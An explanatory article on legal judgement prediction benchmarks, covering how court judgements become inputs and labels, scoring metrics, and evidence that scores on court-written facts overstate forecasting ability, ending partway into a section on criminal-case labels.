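# Legal judgement prediction from case facts: how task design and label construction shape what benchmark scores mean

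## What a court judgement contains and how it becomes a benchmark

Legal judgement prediction (LJP) is the task of outputting a court's decision from a text describing the case. Depending on the court, the decision may be a criminal charge, a prison term, a fine, the share of a claim that a plaintiff wins, or a finding that a state has violated someone's rights. Researchers either train a model on thousands of decided cases or prompt a general-purpose language model, then test it on a benchmark, a collection of cases with known outcomes. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reviews 31 such datasets in six languages. Interest in LJP comes partly from the long backlogs of courts in India, Brazil and elsewhere. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) suggests that predictive models could help lawyers find the weak points in their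 arguments and help clerks decide which cases to take first.

Most of these datasets are built from published judgements, and much of what a score means depends on which parts of the judgement are used as input and which as the label.

### The parts of a judgement

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is short enough to examine part by part. The tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia, and its orders have the force of a court order once a party files them with the provincial court. The heading names the *parties*, Jake Moffatt (the applicant) and Air Canada (the respondent). The *claim* comes next. Moffatt wanted $880 back, as the difference between the full fare and a reduced fare for bereaved travellers.

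The *facts* are the events behind the dispute. Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to a chatbot on the airline's website, customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada did not allow retroactive applications, as another page of its website stated. The *arguments*, or submissions, are what each side wants the decision-maker to accept. Air Canada argued, among other things, that it was not liable for information from its chatbot and that its contract terms protected it.

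In the *reasoning*, the tribunal member applied the law to the facts. A claim of negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and resulting damage. The member found all of these, and rejected the contractual defence because Air Canada had never supplied the terms it relied on. In the *ruling*, the operative part of the judgement, the member ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, and dismissed the rest of the claim.

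Courts elsewhere use much the same parts but name and order them differently. Swiss judgements begin with the *rubrum* (date, judges, parties, topic), followed by the facts, considerations and rulings. *HKJudge* (2026), a corpus of Hong Kong judgements, divides them into heading, introduction, facts, analysis and conclusion. Hwang, Lee and colleagues report in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Korean Legal Language Understanding and Judgement Prediction* that Korean judgements put facts, claims, reasoning and decision in one long section and separate them only loosely.

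Such looseness is common, and it matters when splitting judgements up by program. For *It Depends on the Task* (Sheth, Spanakis and van Dijck, 2026), a law professor and a doctoral student labelled 8,391 sentences from 100 Dutch decisions. Material facts made up 18.2 per cent of the sentences, submissions 15.1, judicial reasoning 27.3 and the court's decision 2.9; the rest had none of these roles. The roles often changed from one sentence to the next, with facts appearing in the middle of the court's assessment, and the most accurate classifier labelled only about two thirds of the test sentences correctly. *Moffatt* mixes these roles too. The member says in the introduction that the claim will mostly succeed, and later, when recounting the events, writes that Moffatt booked the flights "relying on" the chatbot, although reliance is one of the points the member has yet to settle in the reasoning.

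### Criminal and civil cases, trials and appeals

*Moffatt* is a civil case, in which one private party seeks a remedy from another, usually money or the performance of an obligation. The Mississippi Bar's *The Difference Between a Civil and Criminal Case* explains that the government brings a criminal case because the law treats a crime as an act against society, and that a guilty defendant may face a fine, prison or probation. Civil cases also have a lower standard of proof. Moffatt had to show only that the claim was more likely than not to be true, whereas prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials*.

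For a benchmark, criminal and civil judgements differ mainly in what there is to predict. In an example from *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of about 2.7 million Chinese criminal cases, the defendant, Hu, receives 12 months in prison for intentional injury under Article 234 of the criminal law. The charge, the article and the prison term are each possible targets. A civil judgement has a claim instead of a charge, and the ruling means little unless the reader knows what was claimed. An award of $650.88 is most of an $880 claim but would be less than 1% of an $80,000 claim.

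The level of the court matters at least as much. A first-instance court, or trial court, hears witnesses and establishes what happened, and a judge or jury decides who is guilty or liable. According to U.S. Courts, American appeal courts check that the proceedings were fair and that the trial court applied the right law; they do not retry cases or hear new evidence. The division between fact and law varies by country. In Korea, courts at the first two levels consider both, and only the Supreme Court confines itself to law.

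An appeal judgement therefore also includes the decision being appealed. *Identification of Rhetorical Roles of Sentences in Indian Legal Judgments* (2019), which labels Indian Supreme Court cases, gives the lower court's ruling its own category. The outcome also has a different meaning on appeal. In a September 2017 judgement of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, reprinted by Niklaus and colleagues, a woman in a dispute with a disability insurance office had asked a cantonal court to revise an earlier decision. The cantonal court refused to consider her request because she had also appealed against that decision. The Federal Supreme Court held that this reason alone was not enough, allowed the appeal and sent the case back. The dataset labels the outcome "approval", but a model that predicts this label correctly has predicted something about procedure, because the judgement does not address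 whether she was entitled to any benefit. Its account of the facts is a single clause about dates and filings.

### The usual recipe

To make a benchmark, researchers typically extract the facts from each judgement and use them as the model's input. They convert the ruling into a *label*, a machine-readable form of the outcome, used to score the model. They divide the cases into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back. Finally, they run the model on the test set and count how often its output matches the label. A language model that works from a prompt alone may need no training set, but the other steps are the same.

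Xiao and colleagues started from 5.7 million documents on the Chinese courts' public website. They took the section describing the facts as input and extracted law articles, charges and prison terms from the section stating the result by searching for fixed wordings. They then randomly assigned 1,710,856 cases to training and 965,219 to testing. Niklaus and colleagues did much the same with 85,000 Swiss appeals but split them by date, so the test cases (2017 to 2020) are all later than the training cases. A split by date is closer to real use, where the model is applied only to new cases.

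Niklaus and colleagues used only the facts, although they expected higher scores if the court's reasoning was included. They left the reasoning out because a model that needs it can be used only after the court has written it, which is too late to be of much use. Court clerks they consulted estimated that the reasoning takes about 85 per cent of the drafting time for a decision and the facts about 10 per cent, though the split was closer to half and half in criminal matters.

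The label records what the court ordered, so under every label scheme a score measures agreement with the court, even when the court made a mistake. The tribunal in *Moffatt* calculated damages as the price Moffatt paid minus the price with the bereavement discount. It put the first figure at $1,630.36, but the two tickets, at $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36. It put the discounted outbound ticket at $474.23, but the components it lists add up to $464.23. Both errors lowered the award, which on the tribunal's own figures should have been $670.88, $20 more than the order. A model that did the sum correctly would miss the label if the benchmark required the exact amount. Most label schemes are coarser and would hide the error, because "partly granted" fits either figure.

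### Scoring one hundred cases

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the model's output matches the label. Suppose a test set contains 100 appeals, of which the court dismissed 80 and approved 20. Answering "dismissed" every time, without reading the cases, gives an accuracy of 80 per cent. This is the *majority baseline*, the score from always giving the most frequent label.

Suppose Model A reads the facts and answers "approved" in 24 cases. It is right in 12 of them, so it finds 12 of the 20 real approvals and misses 8. It answers "dismissed" in the other 76 cases and is right in 68. Its accuracy is (12 + 68) / 100, or 80 per cent, the same as that of the constant answer, which finds no approvals.

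Precision and recall bring this out. The *precision* for a class is the share of the model's answers of that class that are correct: for approvals, 12 / 24, or 0.50. The *recall* is the share of the cases truly in the class that the model finds: 12 / 20, or 0.60. *F1* combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low if either of the two is low. For approvals it comes to 0.55. The same steps for dismissals give a precision of 68 / 76, a recall of 68 / 80 and an F1 of 0.87. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, here 0.71, so that the 20 approvals count as much as the 80 dismissals. The constant answer earns an F1 of 0.89 on dismissals and, by convention, 0 on approvals, which it never predicts. Its macro-F1 is 0.44.

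*Gain over baseline* puts a score on a scale that starts from what the constant answer achieves:

gain over baseline = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Gain is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that a model achieves. Model B, a better model, answers "approved" 18 times and is right in 14 of those cases. Its accuracy is 90 per cent and the baseline is 80 per cent, so its gain is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.50. On a test set split evenly between two outcomes, the baseline would be 50 per cent and the same accuracy would give a gain of 0.80.

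| | Always "dismissed" | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Precision, approvals | none predicted | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Recall, approvals | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| F1, approvals | 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Precision, dismissals | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Recall, dismissals | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| F1, dismissals | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gain over baseline, accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
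| Gain over baseline, macro-F1 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.71 |

The German-language part of the Swiss benchmark closely resembles the invented set. Niklaus and colleagues report that always answering "dismissal" scores 80.3 on micro-F1, which equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label, and 44.5 on macro-F1. Their best model on macro-F1, a version of the language model BERT adapted to long texts, scored 77.1 and 68.5. Its gain over baseline, as a fraction of the largest possible gain, is therefore about −0.16 on accuracy and 0.43 on macro-F1.

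The two measures can differ much more when there are more classes. In *CAIL2018* the ten most common of 202 charges cover 79 per cent of the cases. A neural network that Xiao and colleagues trained named the right charge in 97.6 per cent of test cases, but its recall averaged over charges was only 21.4 per cent. It must have missed many of the rare charges almost entirely. Some benchmarks also adjust the definitions to their task. When Hwang and colleagues compute F1 for Korean sentences, they count a predicted fine in the wrong range as a false positive, just as they do when the model predicts a fine and the court imposed none.

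### From vote counts to language models

Attempts to predict court decisions by calculation predate the benchmarks. In *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (1957), Fred Kort derived numerical weights for the factual elements of some decided US Supreme Court cases on the right to counsel, then used the weights to predict the remaining cases. Stuart Nagel's *Predicting Court Cases Quantitatively*, from the 1960s, compared correlation, regression and discriminant analysis on 149 civil liberties cases. In such work, people had to read the cases and code the facts. In the 2010s, researchers began to feed the text itself to classifiers. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) traces the text-based task to a 2016 study by Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, who used counts of short word sequences in 584 cases of the European Court of Human Rights. Large public datasets followed from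 2018, with *CAIL2018* among the first, and neural networks replaced word counts. Language models now dominate, and *LexPilot* (2026) lists prompting, systems of several cooperating models and the retrieval of precedents among recent methods. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) uses 30 recent human rights cases to test models that reason at length before answering.

### What a high score leaves open

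Over these decades the models have changed far more than the form of the test. A score of 90 per cent on a benchmark of court decisions still means only that the model's output matched the label in 90 per cent of one set of cases. Any larger claim depends on disputable assumptions about the text, the label and how the model got from one to the other. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, surveyed more than 150 papers and concluded that only about 7 per cent of them predict court decisions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, point out that a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps.

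## Forecasting a decision versus classifying one already written

Whether 7 per cent is a fair figure depends on what counts as prediction. Lawyers use the word for future events, but in machine learning a model "predicts" whenever it labels an example outside its training set, even if the event happened decades ago. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2023), therefore suggested that researchers avoid the word and distinguish three tasks.

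### Three tasks under one name

*Outcome identification* means finding the decision in a text that states it, such as the full judgement. *Outcome-based categorisation* means sorting decided cases by outcome, using parts of the judgement that do not state the outcome. *Forecasting* means predicting a decision using only information available before the court made it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* could be used for outcome identification, categorisation or forecasting. A program that receives the whole decision and returns "$650.88 in damages" has identified the outcome. This is useful for collecting results from thousands of judgements without reading each one. A program that receives only the tribunal's account of the chatbot, the tickets and the refused refund, and answers "mostly granted", has categorised the case. To forecast the outcome, a program would have to work from what Moffatt and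 Air Canada had submitted before the tribunal member decided.

Forecasting differs from classification in that its input text was written before the court's decision. Splitting the Swiss benchmark by date is therefore not enough to make it a forecasting task, since the facts in the newer cases still came from finished judgements. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues apply this distinction to earlier work by Medvedeva's own group. That work also trained on past human rights cases and tested on later ones, but they call it classification because the court wrote the input after it had decided.

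Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, likewise separate legal tasks that predict the future from those that process information. The tasks differ partly in how much of the relevant information the software can observe. When a program sorts or summarises a document, everything it needs is in the document, and the same is true of outcome identification. A forecast, however, may depend on a witness whom nobody has yet questioned.

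### Inputs that are hard to place

Predicting the outcome of an appeal from the lower court's judgement is forecasting, even though the input already contains a ruling, because the appeal court had not yet decided when that judgement was written. Medvedeva and McBride accept two such studies as real predictions. One, on German tax appeals, reached an F1 of 57 per cent. The other, on Brazilian federal appeals, reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.37, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Medvedeva and McBride add that many cases that could be appealed never are, so a model trained on appeals learns from a selected group.

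If a benchmark takes the lower court's ruling from the appeal judgement, in the appeal court's words, the description may reflect the outcome of the appeal. The ruling predates the appeal, but the judges who wrote the description knew whether they were going to uphold it.

A plaintiff's complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, predates the decision. It often gives little beyond one side's allegations, so a model that uses it must forecast without the defence's account. By contrast, the judge's reasons for sentencing, which Hwang and colleagues added to the facts of Korean criminal cases in one experiment, are available only after the judge has chosen a sentence. These reasons need not mention the sentence, and when they don't, the task is still categorisation.

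Some Indian benchmarks are harder to place in either category because of how their papers describe them. In *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024) tried to simulate prediction when a case comes before the court, using only the information available then. They ran a sentence classifier over Indian Supreme Court judgements to extract the facts, the statutes and precedents, the lower courts' rulings and the parties' arguments. They then gave language models the facts alone and added the other material in stages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's F1 was 0.695 with facts alone, 0.696 once statutes and precedents were added, 0.717 with lower-court rulings as well, and 0.737 with arguments too.

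All these inputs come from the finished judgement. The statutes are the ones the court chose to discuss, and the arguments are the court's summary of what counsel said. The experiment therefore does not show whether a model given the parties' actual briefs would improve in the same way.

*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025) presents a larger Indian dataset as a basis for "early-phase predictions", comparable to a judge's view of a case before hearing all the arguments. Ten law students spent a year and a half marking the factual passages in published judgements. The best macro-F1 was about 0.61 on these passages and 0.79 on passages that a legal website's software had labelled as facts. The paper warns that the automatic labels are not entirely reliable, so part of the difference may come from sentences that are not facts. Leaving out the court's reasoning makes this setup more realistic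 than using whole judgements, but the court still wrote the facts after hearing the arguments.

The same problem can arise when the input isn't text. Medvedeva and McBride discuss a system for fair-trial cases in which the user answers questions and a decision tree returns the outcome. Only a judge can answer some questions with authority, so the user has to supply part of the decision. In a study of construction disputes, the "value of the claim" could mean either the sum the plaintiff first asked for, which is known at the start, or a sum that emerged during the proceedings.

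| Input | Target | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Full judgement | Its own ruling | Outcome identification |
| Court-written facts | Ruling in the same judgement | Outcome-based categorisation |
| Court-written facts and the judge's reasons for sentencing | Sentence in the same judgement | Outcome-based categorisation, or identification if the reasons mention the sentence |
| Facts, statutes and arguments extracted from a judgement | Ruling in the same judgement | Outcome-based categorisation |
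| Lower court's judgement | Outcome of the appeal | Forecasting |
| Lower court's ruling as retold in the appeal judgement | Outcome of the appeal | Outcome-based categorisation |
| Plaintiff's complaint | How the lawsuit ends | Forecasting |

### The argument against court-written facts

Most benchmarks fall in the second row of the table. Their input is *court-written facts*, the account of events that the deciding court gives in its published judgement. Medvedeva and McBride argue that scores on such input are no evidence about forecasting, because the court selects these facts, nobody has them before the judgement, and success with them does not carry over to the documents people do have.

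In a trial, each side gives its version of events and revises it in reply to the other. Witnesses may depart at the hearing from what they said earlier. Where the versions conflict, the court chooses between them and then writes down the facts that matter under the legal rules it considers relevant. A fact that bears only on some other rule may never appear in the judgment. Medvedeva and McBride quote a description of the result as "highly selective summaries of the original case record". The tribunal's remark that Moffatt booked the flights "relying on" the chatbot is a small example. The claim about selection is strongest for trial courts. An appeal court that takes over the facts from below has less room to shape them, although it still chooses which to repeat.

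A lawyer advising a client today cannot consult the account of the facts that a judge will write next year. Medvedeva and McBride reject the argument that this account is a fair substitute for earlier sources of the same content, such as a contract, a bank statement or a medical report, because the court's choices affect the substance as well as the wording. The effect is presumably smaller for an unpaid invoice than for a fight with two witnesses, where the court has more to choose between.

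Medvedeva and McBride know of no research in which better scores on court-written facts led to better forecasts, and they cite one experiment as evidence against such a link. They conclude that *CAIL2018* and similar datasets are of little or no help in predicting future judgements. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

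The objection concerns the test set. Medvedeva and McBride accept models trained on judgements, or on anything derived from them, as long as researchers test them on material that predates the decision. They think the most dependable test is to collect documents from pending cases and wait for the courts to rule.

They reviewed 171 English-language papers from 2014 to August 2023 to find out how common the problem is. Of these, 78 used cases from China and at least 27 used cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Only 12 papers used data suitable for forecasting, and 7 of those worked from text. Three more might qualify, but their data is private. Medvedeva's doctoral dissertation, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions*, also finds that most available systems cannot forecast.

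The 12 suitable papers cover nine courts and report accuracies between 56 and 79 per cent. Some worked from coded variables, including two studies of the US Supreme Court that reached about 70 per cent with a database of 240 expert-coded variables. Another study added the oral argument and reached 74 per cent. Only one of the text-based papers in this group exceeded 70 per cent. Many of the papers outside this group report scores above 90 per cent, including 99 per cent for French courts and 98 per cent for the European Court of Human Rights.

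The survey cannot show that using suitable data lowers a model's accuracy by the 20 or 30 points these ranges suggest. The studies differ in their courts, their labels and the share of cases with the most common outcome, all of which affect accuracy. They may also test different tasks. In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) note that the French study used the entire case description as input, which they say may explain its high score. A fairer comparison gives the same models both kinds of document for the same cases.

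### The same cases with earlier documents

The European Court of Human Rights publishes enough to compare forecasting a decision with classifying one already written. When an application passes the first formal checks, the court may *communicate* it to the government concerned by sending a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions for the government to answer. In a Hungarian case from 2014, it asked whether cramped prison conditions amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. The court puts these documents online, often years before it decides.

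Medvedeva and colleagues linked the communicated cases to the decisions that followed. They trained each model twice on the same cases, once using the communicated documents and once using the facts sections of the final judgements. The label was whether the court found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Cases the court had declared inadmissible on their merits counted as "no violation". In each run, they trained the model on cases from earlier years and tested it on cases from a single later year.

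For 2019, H-BERT, a version of BERT that processes long documents piece by piece, had an accuracy of 92 per cent and a macro-F1 of 0.92 on the final judgements, compared with 65 per cent and 0.64 on the communicated cases. Always answering "violation" would have been right in 57.6 per cent of the cases, so the gain over baseline, measured as a share of the largest possible gain, fell from 0.81 to 0.17.

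The table gives the macro-F1 of H-BERT and of a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that works from short word sequences.

| Test year | H-BERT, final judgements | H-BERT, communicated cases | SVM, final judgements | SVM, communicated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 2018 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
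| 2020 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Medvedeva and McBride cite the 2019 result, which shows the widest gap of the five years. H-BERT's gap was between 0.16 and 0.18 each year from 2016 to 2018, which is probably a better guide to the usual difference. In 2020 the order reversed because the score on final judgements fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues found no explanation in the length or vocabulary of the 2020 cases, the mix of countries or the court's policies, and they treat the year as an anomaly.

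The comparison between H-BERT and the SVM is the best support in the data for the claim that success on final judgements does not carry over to forecasting. On final judgements, H-BERT beat the SVM by 5 to 13 points in every year from 2016 to 2019. On communicated cases, its lead was never more than 2 points, and in 2019 it was slightly behind. Choosing H-BERT for its results on final judgements would therefore have brought almost no gain in forecasting.

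The reason for the drop in scores is less clear. The facts sections are somewhat longer than the communicated documents, about 2,000 words against 1,800, so Medvedeva and colleagues cut them to the same length and ran the SVM again. Its score hardly changed in 2018 and 2020 and rose from 0.79 to 0.83 in 2019. They take this as a sign that the ruling influences how the court writes up the facts.

The cut rules out length as the explanation. Another possible explanation is that the court has also heard the government by the time of the judgement, so its account contains information that the applicant's version lacks. In the 2019 forecasts, H-BERT was better at recognising violations (F1 of 0.67) than non-violations (0.61), whereas on final judgements it did about equally well on both. A one-sided input would have this effect, but the test set also contained more violations than non-violations,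 which tends to raise the F1 for violations.

The court communicates only about 15 to 20 per cent of applications, and the summary of a communicated case does not exist when a person is deciding whether to apply. Medvedeva and McBride note that a forecast based on the summary could help an applicant decide later whether to accept a settlement. A tool for people who have not yet applied would need testing on their own accounts of events, or on the rulings of their national courts, in many languages.

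### Evidence lists from Chinese civil cases

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, made a similar comparison for Chinese civil cases and found a much smaller difference. Their benchmark contains 657 first-instance cases of ten types, including sales contracts, inheritance and personal injury. For each case, it gives the plaintiff's claims, the items of evidence each side submitted, the facts the court found, and whether each claim was fully supported, partially supported or rejected.

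In one case, a landlord claimed 142,082.15 yuan in unpaid rent, fees and penalties from a restaurant tenant. The landlord's evidence indicated that the tenant was still on the premises on 7 July 2023, while the tenant submitted a closure application and a chat record to prove it had moved out at the end of May. The court found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed the rent for June, and it awarded 35,752.06 yuan. A model has to resolve this conflict only if it receives the evidence list rather than the facts as the court found them.

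Liu and colleagues prompted language models in three ways. In the first, the model received the claims and the evidence list. In the second, it wrote out the facts it expected the court to find, then predicted the result from those facts and the evidence. In the third, it received the claims and the court's actual findings. The table shows the percentage of claims for which general-purpose models chose the right result. Always answering "fully supported" would be right for 38.7 per cent of claims.

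| Model | Evidence list | Evidence list and predicted facts | Court-found facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8 | 52.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1 | 48.1 | 49.5 |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.2 |
| Average | 46.7 | 48.2 | 50.5 |

These models scored 3.7 percentage points lower on average when they worked from evidence instead of court-found facts. Liu and colleagues report this as a 7.42 per cent decrease, relative to the score on court-found facts. When the models predicted the facts first, they recovered 38.5 per cent of the loss, or about 1.4 points.

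Court-written facts therefore do not guarantee a high score. Even when given the court's findings, the best model was wrong on more than four claims in ten. This result probably differs from the human rights experiment partly because Liu and colleagues did not train the models on their cases. A classifier trained on hundreds or thousands of judgements can learn how a court tends to word its facts when it is about to find a violation. A model that is only prompted has less chance to learn these patterns, unless its original training included similar judgements.

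The models also rank in nearly the same order with either input. On this dataset, a model's score on court-found facts therefore partly predicts its score on evidence, contrary to the strictest reading of Medvedeva and McBride's argument. However, these models differ greatly in strength, and the ranking of more closely matched models might change with the input.

The evidence lists also only approximate pre-decision documents, because GPT-4o extracted them from the published judgements. Legal experts had already removed cases whose judgements described the evidence too vaguely. The lists contain the court's summaries of what the parties submitted, usually with a note of what each item was meant to prove. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the original evidence would contain details that the summaries lack, so real case files might give a higher score.

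The order of the evidence can matter more than whether a model is given evidence or court-found facts. For cases in which both sides had submitted evidence, Liu and colleagues changed only the order and had the models predict the facts and then the result. With the plaintiff's evidence last, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a complete loss for the plaintiff in 1.8 per cent of cases, and its accuracy was 39.8 per cent. With the defendant's evidence last, it predicted a complete loss in 18.4 per cent of cases, close to the true share of 17.2 per cent, and its accuracy was 49.6 per cent. This difference of about ten points is larger than the accuracy the model gained from being given court-found facts instead of evidence. Studies that compare inputs therefore need to fix and report the order, because otherwise their results may reflect the layout of the prompt.

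### Complaints and court files

American courts make more of their case files accessible, at least to those who pay for them. For *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo and colleagues collected about 10,800 complaints from class actions, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of many people with the same grievance. They kept the plaintiff's factual background and legal allegations but removed the descriptions of the parties, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned about particular companies. The label was whether the plaintiff won or lost, and 50.8 per cent lost. Accuracy ranged from 63 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and which parts of the complaint it received.

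Semo and colleagues also asked lawyers and final-year law students to judge 200 of the complaints. They were right in 53 per cent of cases, barely better than a coin toss, and in 60 per cent of those where they felt confident. A language model trained on the other complaints was right in 63 per cent of the 200 and in 67 per cent of the cases where the humans felt confident. In an earlier Indian experiment, which Semo and colleagues cite for contrast, legal experts agreed with the court 94 per cent of the time, but they had both the facts and the court's reasoning. The two groups judged different cases in different countries, so the gap between 53 and 94 per cent does not measure what court-written text adds. Semo and colleagues also did not test their models on court-written facts from the same class actions.

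In about nine cases out of ten, the label these models predict reflects how the parties ended the dispute rather than a court's decision. Settlements, which count as wins, make up 48.6 per cent of the dataset, and unopposed dismissals, which count as losses, make up another 42.2 per cent. A lawyer reading a complaint for its legal merits could understand it perfectly and still fail to predict whether the defendant would pay to settle. This may explain some of the poor human result.

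In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in state and federal courts across 12 US states. At each document in a case's file, their model gives separate probabilities that the case will end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement.

Several rules keep later information out. The researchers removed the document recording the end of each case and everything filed on or after that date. The model uses only cases that ended before the new case began, both to find similar cases and to calculate the past results of judges and law firms. The test set is the most recent 20% of cases by start date.

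The system first uses a language model to answer fixed questions about each document, such as the area of law, the remedy sought and the status of any pending motions, and to write a short summary. It then converts the texts into numerical vectors and finds the resolved cases with the most similar files. Finally, a set of decision trees combines this information with details of the parties, judges and law firms. The five most influential features all record how often plaintiffs won in the most similar earlier cases.

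The outcome predicted as most probable was correct for 61 per cent of the test documents. Always answering "settlement" would have been right for 45 per cent, so the predictions achieved 0.29 of the possible gain over that baseline. Much of this gain came from basic features, such as the type of case, the parties and the stage of the proceedings, which alone gave 58 per cent accuracy.

Some forecasts were far more reliable than the average. When the model gave a plaintiff's win a probability above 90 per cent, it was right 97 per cent of the time, and for losses the figure was 95 per cent. It made such confident forecasts for about one document in twenty. When the predicted probability of a win was in the middle of the range, only around half of the forecasts were correct. The single figure of 61 per cent does not show that a lawyer could use a model like this by trusting it in the few clear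 cases and ignoring it in the rest.

Some of the confident forecasts may come after a judge has settled most of the dispute, because the file at any point may include rulings on motions to dismiss the case or to decide it without a trial. Such rulings are legitimate input, since a litigant would know about them. The percentages are also calculated over documents, so a case with many filings weighs more than a short one. Long cases are harder to predict, so the share of correct forecasts might be higher if every case counted equally. Lera and colleagues also code a settlement as a loss if the file records only a dismissal, so some forecasts are scored as wrong, and others as right, only because of how the case was labelled.

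On average, forecasts did not improve as a case proceeded and more of the facts emerged. Among cases with the same number of documents, the model was about as uncertain late in the proceedings as at the start. The law may leave the hardest cases open, or what decides them may never enter the public file. Lera and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

### Why a lower score is not all removed leakage

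The usual reply to Medvedeva and McBride is that researchers use judgements because those are what courts publish. Complaints, briefs and evidence may be available only on paper, only for a fee, only for higher courts or not at all. Medvedeva and McBride concede this, but note that the US Supreme Court publishes most of the parties' filings and that Danish Supreme Court decisions appear together with the lower courts' rulings. The shortage of documents explains why so few of the 171 papers could forecast decisions, but it doesn't justify calling the other experiments forecasts.

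A more substantial reply is that the drop in scores may have causes other than *leakage*, which is information that reveals the outcome and would not exist before the decision. Court-written facts may contain leakage that early documents lack, but early documents also lack evidence that later decides the case. Without that evidence, even a model that did not rely on leakage would score lower, as would a good lawyer. The drop therefore does not measure how much leakage alone inflated the original score.

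*LexPilot* shows how large that effect can be. The benchmark contains two versions of an imagined consultation for each of 432 Chinese civil cases, one complete and one without the details the dispute depends on. It scores predictions with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises confusing "supported" with "dismissed" more heavily than a smaller error. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.646 with the complete version and 0.431 with the incomplete one. When the model could first question a simulated client, it scored 0.518. The same process generated both versions, so a court's writing style cannot explain the difference between their scores.

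The comparison still involves some hindsight. The researchers identified the points in dispute from the court's judgement, and the complete version includes the facts that the court treated as important. A real client would not know which facts those are. In a small pilot study for *LexPilot*, 16 students read about a case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students mentioned 87 per cent of the key details, while the other students mentioned 68 per cent.

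Information that officials add as a case proceeds can also raise scores. Medvedeva and colleagues describe a study in which models predicted whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. The best weighted F1 was 0.52 from the complaint text alone and 0.70 with the codes that intake staff had assigned to the allegations. These codes existed before the decision, so a forecast made at that stage can fairly use them, but someone with legal knowledge had already done part of the sorting.

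A score from early documents is best read as the accuracy possible at one stage of a case with one set of papers. Lera and colleagues call the predictability they measured a lower bound because private evidence and negotiations could only improve the forecasts. To isolate the effect of leakage, an experiment would have to give a model everything that was before the court, including both sides' submissions, the evidence and a hearing transcript, but nothing the court wrote afterwards. Semo and colleagues describe a Chinese dataset of 70,500 private lending cases that comes closer to this than most, since it includes the plaintiff's claims and a record of the debate in court.

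The last reply is that categorisation can be worthwhile in itself. Liu and colleagues divide a judge's work into finding the facts and applying the law to them. A model given facts written by the court doesn't have to find them, but if it applies the law well, it may still be doing something of legal interest. Medvedeva and colleagues, although they insist on forecasting, consider classifying final judgements useful for finding out which factors and arguments matter to a court.

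This defence is partly right, but the two parts of the work overlap. A court that omits a fact as irrelevant has already made a legal judgement, and the model benefits from it. The separation would be cleaner if someone other than the deciding court had written the facts, as when both parties agree on a statement of them, or when an appeal concerns only the law and the lower court's findings stand.

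The task's name matters most when people outside research start using the models. Medvedeva and McBride cite ADELE, an academic project on Italian and Bulgarian value-added tax cases. Its website lets users enter their own claims and returns a prediction, although the researchers had neither trained nor tested the system on user-written claims.

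## Criminal outcomes as labels: charges, prison terms and fines

A benchmark's designers have to choose the label as well as the input. In criminal cases, they can take the label from the ruling, using the law article the defendant broke, the charge, the length of the prison term or the amount of the fine. Models now predict the charge almost perfectly on some Chinese datasets, but they often get the prison term wrong in the same cases. The error rate for prison terms depends heavily on how the researchers turned the term into a label.

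### From law article to fine

*Distinguish Confusion in Legal Judgment Prediction via Revised Relation Knowledge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the outputs with a bribery case. Gong, a company manager in China, used his control over coal-unloading contracts to favour one team and took 40,000 yuan from the team's leader.

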